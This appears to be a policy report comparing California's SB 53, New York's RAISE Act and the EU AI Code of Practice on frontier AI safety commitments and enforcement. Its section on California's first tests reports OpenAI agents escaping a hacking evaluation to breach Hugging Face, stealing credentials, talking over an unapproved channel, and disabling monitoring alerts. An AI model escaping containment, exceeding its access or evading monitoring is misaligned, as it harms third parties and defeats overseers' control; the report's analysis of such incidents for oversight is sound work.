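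These protections do not cover contractors, who may include the outside specialists a company hires to test its models. *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, lists contractors among the people protected, but the legislature removed them from the bill before passing it.

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. The penalty section does not provide for a court order to withdraw a model, although other California laws might. SB 1047 would have explicitly authorised the Attorney General to seek such orders.

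### One promise, three outcomes

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that an outside team will spend four weeks trying to defeat the safeguards of any model that crosses its biological weapons threshold. The framework also promises that the company will not release the model until it has fixed whatever the team finds.

If the company keeps the promise, the law has little effect. The team spends four weeks testing and finds two ways around the safeguards, which the company fixes before release. Its transparency report describes the testing. The company might have done this voluntarily, but the law now makes a false report illegal, so readers have somewhat more reason to believe the report.

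Now suppose a competitor is about to launch a similar model, and the company releases its own after one week of testing. The company has violated its framework, and the Attorney General can sue even if the model harms nobody. If the transparency report claims the full four weeks, that false statement is another violation, and if it admits to one week, it is evidence of the first. In either case, the law protects an employee who worked on the testing and reports the violation to the Attorney General.

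In the third case the company faces the same competitor but changes its framework first. On Monday its managers replace "four weeks" with "a period we consider appropriate", and on Tuesday they release the model after one week of testing. The release complies with the new wording. SB 53 requires the company to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, but the company doesn't have to give advance notice or get anyone's permission. The law sets no standard for the justification, so a true statement that competitors have released comparable models would probably be enough.

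The text leaves some doubt about which version of the framework binds a company between a change and its publication. If the company took the full 30 days to publish, the public would be reading an abandoned promise for a month. The Attorney General might argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, or that leaving the old one online was misleading. The company would answer that the 30 days would be pointless if a change had no effect until publication. A company that broke a promise could also claim later that it had changed the framework before doing so, and investigators would need its internal records to check.

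A company could limit its own ability to weaken its framework quickly. The framework has to describe how the company updates it, and could say that no weakening takes effect until 90 days after publication. Applying a weaker version sooner would then breach the framework. The company could still remove the 90-day rule, but the removal would also take 90 days to take effect. SB 53 does not require such a rule, but would make it enforceable. A foreign official looking for a firm commitment should check whether the framework has one, because it would show that the company had given up some of its freedom to weaken the framework.

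### Whether the law rewards vague promises

One objection to this design is that it penalises companies for being precise. If a second company had promised only "appropriate external testing", it could have released its model after one week without breaking or rewriting its commitment. The company that promised four weeks must either risk a lawsuit or publicly weaken its promise, and its lawyers are likely to advise vaguer wording next time. New York's statute creates the same incentive. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises companies to make their public commitments "match actual testing, approvals, and release practices". A company can do that by testing more or, more cheaply, by promising less.

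Defenders of the law can reply that it constrains companies by making them revise their promises in public. A company has to publish the weaker version and justify it, and employees, customers and journalists can compare it with the old one. SaferAI's researchers had found companies weakening earlier commitments without clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to justify any material change. In a letter of support quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic argued that without the law, companies could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The law also limits how vague a framework can be, because the Attorney General can sue if it leaves out any of the ten required matters.

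Publicity constrains a company only if people whose opinion matters to it object. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and announced the change. Other companies may have decided against similar changes to avoid having to defend them, but outsiders would not hear of those decisions.

The reply is more convincing for promises that companies have already made. A company that has published a figure of four weeks must explain why it is dropping that figure, while a company writing its first framework can omit the figure without explaining why. The law may therefore slow the weakening of existing promises but discourage companies from making new, precise ones.

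Foreign officials may also learn too late that a company has weakened its framework. The 30-day rule lets a company disclose the change up to a month after making it, when the model may already be available worldwide. Officials would then know to stop relying on the promise, but it would be too late to prepare for the release.

### What the legislature removed

The committee's analysis also lists what the legislature narrowed to meet opponents' concerns. The main changes were these.

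| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General could do it by regulation | Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature |
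| Critical safety incidents | Some kinds counted without actual harm | Three of the four kinds require harm |
| False or misleading statements | No good-faith exception | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Subject to public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |

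For anyone trying to rely on a company's framework, the loss of the audits probably matters most. In the second case above, an auditor could have found that the outside team stopped after one week, even if no employee came forward and the transparency report was false. As enacted, the law depends on what companies report and what employees are willing to disclose. Illinois has since included independent audits in a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

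The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted further changes. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted enforcement to focus on material failures. They also asked the legislature to give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. This would have left the duty to follow the framework with almost no effect. The company that released its model after one week of testing could have completed the other three weeks within the 60 days and argued that it had corrected the violation.

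The same groups objected that the revenue threshold lets smaller developers avoid the framework duty even if their models are just as dangerous. Newsom's experts had also warned against thresholds based on developer size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. Raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million widened this gap.

### How New York's final law differs

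The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bill S8828, contains the final version of the RAISE Act. It replaced the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, so descriptions of the 2025 text are unreliable guides to the current law. The amendment adopts California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, its list of ten matters, its ban on misleading statements and its 30-day rule. New York would treat the hypothetical promise about four weeks of testing in much the same way, except that a repeat violation could bring a larger penalty.

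The two laws require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers call them identical. But New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. The industry groups had thanked California's legislators for changing the level of detail required there. New York's wording might give a prosecutor a better case against a framework full of phrases like "as appropriate", though a company could write at length about its procedures and still set a lax threshold.

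New York gives frontier developers much less time than California to report a critical safety incident. A developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Suppose engineers have grounds for such a belief on 2 March and confirm the incident on 10 March. New York must receive the report by 5 March. California allows 15 days from discovery, so its deadline would be 17 March if the incident counts as discovered on 2 March, or 25 March if it counts as discovered only on confirmation. Both states require developers to warn an appropriate authority of an imminent danger within 24 hours. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a developer that gives this warning must still send New York the 72-hour report.

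New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contact people, and a privately held company must also list everyone who has owned 5% or more of it at any time in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. Registration is less than a licence, because the act gives officials no safety grounds for refusing a statement. After a hearing, the state can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that fails to file.

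A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, receives these statements and the incident reports. Large developers pay pro rata fees that cover the cost of administering the act. They also send the office quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. They need the office's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas California lets developers choose one themselves.

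The office's power to make rules is probably the most important difference over the long run. California's legislature dropped a narrower version of this power for its Attorney General before passing SB 53. The New York office can write rules to implement the act and can add reporting or publication requirements. For example, it could require companies to provide information after an incident or to send it their frameworks directly. It could use these powers to learn much more about whether companies follow their frameworks. The act does not expressly allow it to set safety thresholds, and a company would probably challenge an attempt to do so as going beyond implementation.

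New York's act, unlike California's, has no whistleblower provisions, so employees who report that their company violated its framework have to rely on whatever protection other laws give them.

When Hochul signed the original bill and announced the agreed amendments, she described a "unified benchmark" with California, while Assemblymember Alex Bores claimed that the law went beyond SB 53 in significant ways (New York Governor's Office, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). Hochul's description fits the duties concerning the framework, and Bores's claim is fair on supervision and incident reporting.

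### New York's preparations before 1 January 2027

By late November 2026 New York had set up most of the system for administering the RAISE Act. The supervisory office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that in September Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened the registration portal on 10 November and that large developers have until 1 January to register. A spokeswoman would not give details of how the state would act against a company that failed to register.

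Hochul also opened a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. California's SB 53 does not provide for a comparable review. The reviewers cannot make a company raise its thresholds, but they may notice when a framework is vague or when a new version is weaker than the last.

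The National Law Review reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. It also cites Department of Financial Services guidance that internal-use summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. On that schedule, developers would have to submit summaries for the first quarter of 2027 by 30 April.

Hochul is already considering additions to the law. One is a requirement for kill switches, emergency mechanisms to isolate or shut down an advanced model acting out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). California dropped a similar requirement along with SB 1047. If New York adopted one, companies would have to provide kill switches whether or not they had promised them in their frameworks.

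## The first tests of California's law

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into another company's servers. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion in November, but brought both claims under much older laws.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

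In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone cause significant harm by hacking. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

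OpenAI replied that this model did not need the safeguards. The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring them whenever a model poses a high cyber risk. OpenAI says a model needs them only if it poses that risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long stretches without human help. The quoted phrase comes from the safety report OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's own wording was "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

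The admission helps OpenAI in one way, because it is hard to prove that a company broke an unclear promise. But OpenAI wrote the promise and could have clarified it before the release, as the Midas Project pointed out. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, though it is an open question whether they would read a safety framework the same way.

It also matters whether the safety report clarified the promise or changed it. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI's statement weakened the promise, and SB 53 required OpenAI to publish and justify the change within 30 days. OpenAI had nothing to publish if its own reading was correct. It did not revise the framework's text, which in September was still the April 2025 version, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company.

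Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown it in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A prosecutor would therefore have to win on both the meaning of the framework and a technical judgement that OpenAI made using tests it chose itself.

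The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action over the model since. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something some people had claimed.

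### A second, narrower framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain considers it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and points to these differences.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model with "critical" capabilities | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such promise |
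| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards | No such role |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

OpenAI can keep following the older document, and it did pause some work on a later model, Astra, as the model approached the critical level for cyber risk. But if OpenAI treats only the new document as its SB 53 framework, it can break a promise found only in the old one without violating the duty to comply. The ban on misleading statements would still apply if OpenAI falsely claimed to be following the old framework.

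The European rules also gave OpenAI a reason to write the second document, so the timing does not show that the Midas Project's complaint led to it. Still, SB 53 seemed likely to encourage lawyers to advise companies to promise less, and that advice would produce much the same result. A foreign official who wants to know what OpenAI must legally do should read the newer, weaker document.

### Was the Hugging Face intrusion a reportable incident?

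In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, and the agents stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules in force at the time. Whether the incident had to be disclosed depends on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, because a developer has to report only the four kinds of event in that definition.

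| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft of, a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury | Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems | No reported theft of weights, and no reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control | Nothing reported close to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
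| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents | No reported injury |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents got past OpenAI's controls and communicated through a channel it had not approved | Whether they deceived OpenAI, and whether the exception for tests applies |

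The first three kinds are fairly easy to rule out on the reported facts. The fourth is a closer call.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI ran. That reading seems too broad. The exception covers a test designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI designed this one to measure how well its models could hack. KQED writes that the models "were not told to leave the building". If a lab asks a model to attack a practice target and the model escapes and attacks a real company, the test was not designed to produce that escape.

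Deception is harder to establish. An agent that exploits a software flaw defeats a control but doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. Using a stolen password is closer to deception because it involves posing as someone else, but the agents did this to Hugging Face, a third party, and not to OpenAI. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the unapproved channel. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using an improvised message board as early as May but didn't understand its significance, which suggests that the agents were not hiding it very well.

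OpenAI has also acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not run on these evaluations, so the agents could not have subverted them. A developer that monitors its models less is therefore less likely to have an incident of the fourth kind, and less likely to notice one.

So the claim that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident is probably right, but a lawyer could argue otherwise. The public cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, because the state keeps these reports confidential. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident.

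A later disclosure fits the fourth kind better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. The state would still need to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

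New York has adopted the same four-part definition, so its 72-hour deadline would not have helped here. But its new office could use its rulemaking power to require reports of escapes that injure nobody. California would have to amend its statute to do the same.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

A company's duty to follow its own framework does not depend on a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so an incident can be exempt from reporting and still involve a violation. Politico described the incident as outside the enforcement rules, but that would be correct only if OpenAI had kept every relevant promise in its framework or had made none.

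By July the relevant document was probably the Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain interprets as applying largely to models that OpenAI has released to outside users. If the framework does not promise to contain models during internal tests, the agents' escape did not breach it. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address the risks of internal use, but a thin paragraph that promises almost nothing might satisfy the law.

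If the framework does contain a promise about internal testing, events in the weeks before the attack could show that OpenAI broke it. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The state would have a strong case if OpenAI had promised to suspend testing after a containment failure, but a weak one if it had promised only to respond appropriately.

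Bonta's lawsuit makes an allegation of this type. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. The same facts would support a claim under SB 53 if those policies were part of the framework that OpenAI published under that law, but SB 53 would not make unpublished procedures binding.

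### How the states responded

The first joint response came from the attorneys general of fifteen other states, all Republicans according to Whitford's *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In a letter dated 3 August (4 August in some reports) and issued by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. They demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop this type of hacking test until it could show that it could run one safely. Alabama then opened its own investigation under its consumer protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

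Bonta had not signed the letter, but he opened a formal investigation. Its possible legal grounds were SB 53, California's general laws on business conduct, and the agreement he made with OpenAI in 2025 when he allowed the company to restructure. That agreement requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. It also gives a committee of the nonprofit's board the power to halt a model's release. The committee's chair has testified that the committee formally requested two delays.

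Politico's report on the investigation, as summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), mentions the restructuring agreement as background. Bonta said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, but he did not list SB 53. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced a demand for information at the end of September. It does not mention SB 53 or say which laws OpenAI might have broken.

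The lawsuit followed on 16 November. Its first claim is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. That law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice that violates another statute can count as unlawful, so a breach of SB 53 could support this claim. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community. Neither claim is based on the restructuring agreement.

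The older laws offer Bonta some advantages. He does not have to prove that the intrusion was a critical safety incident or that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, but in this case he is also asking for injunctions to change how OpenAI tests its models, and for the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is a tiny fraction of SB 53's maximum, so he probably did not choose the older laws for their fines.

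The investigation has already produced information that the public did not get through SB 53. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the state. No court has ruled on the allegations.

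Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, but they too have sued under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

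On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

Some critics doubted the company's motives because it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Calvin, whose organisation supported the bill, said OpenAI had subpoenaed his communications with California lawmakers about it, according to The Decoder. He called this an attempt at intimidation. He still welcomed the August proposal because many policymakers had not yet accepted that a model could be dangerous before its release.

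Another suspicion was that costly rules would protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, called such rules a "moat" in an interview for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), though he added that the protections might be necessary anyway. The cost to smaller companies would depend on which tier of SB 53 the new duty joined. If it applied only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, as the framework duty does, start-ups would be exempt. If it applied to every developer above the computing threshold, Kimura's objection would be much stronger.

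The proposal's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face but apparently not the earlier warning signs, when the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems, because OpenAI is not a third party. A duty to monitor models also doesn't require a company to tell the state what it finds. To close the reporting gap, the legislature would also have to change the definition of a critical safety incident so that an escape counts even if nobody is hurt.

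OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported that the changes might not pass in time. By early October, Governor Newsom had signed two bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. When Bonta's office announced the subpoena, it named two recent AI laws. These concern companion chatbots for children and toys containing chatbots, and would not change what developers must report about an escape. SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was done. Calvin told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom vetoed, would have required companies to do more to prevent such losses of control.

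### What an unpunished allegation shows

The lack of a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex is weak evidence that SB 53 is ineffective. The Attorney General may have investigated and found no violation, may still be investigating, may have decided that the ambiguous wording made the case too hard to win, or may not want to enforce the law. Officials in other countries can't tell which, because his office does not comment on investigations.

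A rough calculation with invented numbers shows that the silence is only weak evidence that the Attorney General is unwilling to enforce SB 53 against a leading company. Suppose the official thinks the Attorney General is equally likely to be willing or unwilling, and that there is a 50% chance OpenAI broke its framework. The official also expects a willing Attorney General to act publicly on a real breach within ten months 30% of the time. Ten months of silence then has a probability of 85% if the Attorney General is willing and 100% if he is not, so the official's belief that he is willing should fall only from 50% to 46%. If a willing Attorney General would act on 90% of real breaches within three years, three years of silence should lower that belief to about 35%.

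The prosecutor's silence is no evidence that OpenAI complied, either. A company's clean record in a law's first year is little evidence of compliance when outsiders cannot see its tests and the prosecutor does not explain why he has not brought a case.

In November, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI even though California benefits from its AI companies. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the boom helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit eases one worry about relying on American enforcement, which was that California might protect its own companies. It also makes it less plausible that SB 53 has gone unused because Bonta is afraid of OpenAI, and more plausible that the law is hard to use.

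But Bonta sued after a victim had noticed the attack and OpenAI had admitted responsibility. If a company quietly skips a promised safeguard, there may be no victim to report it, and that is the type of breach a foreign government would most need California to catch. SB 53 also did not entitle foreign victims to a warning. Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

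## The European Union: a voluntary code backed by a binding statute

California's SB 53 gives the European Union no more right to a warning than it gives Australia. But the EU has its own law for the most advanced AI models, the AI Act, which covers American developers who offer their models in Europe. The EU adopted it in June 2024, more than a year before California enacted SB 53. At the time, American companies had made only voluntary promises about catastrophic risk, so European governments had no American statute to rely on.

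### The Act and the Code

The AI Act binds any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the company is based outside the EU, as the law firm Steptoe notes. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply.

Under Article 53 of the Act, all these companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that comes with the most powerful capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread at scale. One way for a model to fall into this class is to match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The text of Article 55 in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* requires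 a company with such a model to:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, including those that arise during development;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

These duties are binding but very general. Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how many days count as an undue delay. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply such details. Nine independent experts led the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025, according to *EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law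 firm Latham & Watkins.

A company that follows the Code can cite this as evidence of compliance, but under the Code's own terms the evidence is not conclusive. A harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request, has a stronger legal effect. A company that meets one is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a company tested its model too little. If the company had met a harmonised standard on testing, the Office would have to presume that the testing was adequate unless it had grounds to find otherwise. If the company had only followed the Code, the Office would have to take that into account but could more easily reach a different conclusion. Under Article 55, companies may rely on codes only until a harmonised standard is published.

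### The safety chapter step by step

A signatory must first write a framework that defines and justifies tiers of risk and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

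The company next identifies the model's risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists four that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also search for other systemic risks and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm. This goes beyond what most companies had volunteered. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

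For each risk, the company then tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity, using either numbers or verbal ratings. It also uses outside information, such as research papers and records of past incidents.

The company compares the results with its tiers, allowing a safety margin for things like undiscovered capabilities or safeguards that users learn to evade. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The Seoul signatories promised something similar in 2024, but under SB 53 a company must stop only if its own framework requires it.

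If the risks are too high, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access to a few users first. It also has to state which kinds of attackers its security is meant to keep out. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

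The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable circumstances that would invalidate that conclusion. It must include five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only flattering results, and the Office can ask for more. The company must also describe the access it gave outside evaluators, or explain why it used none. It can submit the full report up to 15 days late if it promptly sends an interim version and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

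Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and the review must cover any failures to follow them. They must generally update the Model Report for their most capable models every six months. If a company plans a change that would undermine its reasons for considering a model safe, it must update the report before the change reaches the market.

The last step concerns serious incidents, for which the Code sets these deadlines.

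| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of data or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company knows, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in an incident. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

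The Code appears to cover two kinds of event that California's definition leaves out. It would probably require a report within five days if thieves copied a model's weights, even if no one had yet been hurt. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would also be reportable, as a cyberattack. But lawyers at Latham & Watkins caution that the Code's criteria for a reportable incident are unclear.

### Who decides whether a framework is good enough

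The main difference from California is that the AI Office can judge whether a company's commitments are adequate, as well as whether the company kept them. California's Attorney General can check only whether the framework covers the ten required matters and whether the company did what it promised.

The company in the earlier example promised four weeks of outside testing, changed this on Monday to "a period we consider appropriate", and released its model on Tuesday after one week. It probably complied with SB 53. If it had signed the Code, it would have to send the AI Office the new framework within five business days, with a record of what it changed and why. Its Model Report, due by Tuesday, would have to explain why one week of testing was enough to find the risks acceptable. If the Office found the explanation weak, it could examine the model itself. The company can rewrite its framework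 on its own, but Article 55 still requires it to assess and reduce the risks.

The model would still go on sale on Tuesday, because the Code does not make companies wait for approval. The Office also has to work with loose standards, since signatories choose their own risk tiers and the Code relies heavily on words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art". The Code is not much more precise than SB 53, but it gives officials more authority to interpret the imprecise words.

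The term "state-of-the-art" at least allows comparisons between companies. If one developer already gives outside testers four weeks, another will find it harder to claim that one week is the best current practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched safety measures in a draft of the Code with passages from companies' public documents, and an official could use this type of evidence. Such comparisons would help less if all the leading companies lowered their standards together.

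OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for both California and the EU, would be a good test. Its statement that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders is almost impossible to violate. This wording protects OpenAI in California, but the EU could treat it as a reason to find the framework inadequate.

### OpenAI, xAI and Meta

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. None of the 17 Chinese companies that endorsed their industry alliance's safety commitments in 2024 is on the list.

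For a model with systemic risk on the EU market, the consequences are as follows.

| | OpenAI (signed everything) | xAI (signed the safety chapter) | Meta (refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 duties | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| How it can show that it meets the safety duties | By following the Code | By following the Code | By other adequate means |
| How it can show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties | By following the Code | By other adequate means | By other adequate means |
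| Code commitments that count when the Commission sets a fine | All chapters | Safety chapter | None |
| AI Office's powers to investigate and punish | Full | Full | Full |

On catastrophic risk, xAI is in the same position as OpenAI. Meta must persuade the Commission that its own methods satisfy Article 55, which could involve more paperwork and less certainty. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins think the AI Office may in practice expect non-signatories to meet a standard comparable to the Code's, though holding them to the Code itself would undermine its voluntary nature.

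The AI Office said that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that did not implement the whole Code immediately as acting in good faith and would not penalise them. Signatories also have a joint taskforce, chaired by the Office, that discusses how to apply the Code.

Signing the Code is fairly weak evidence of a company's intentions, because the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign. A company might sign simply because doing so is the easier way to show compliance. Meta's refusal is likewise only weak evidence that it intends to take less care. If a signatory later abandoned the Code, as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause, it would still have to meet the four duties in Article 55.

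### The powers that began in August 2026

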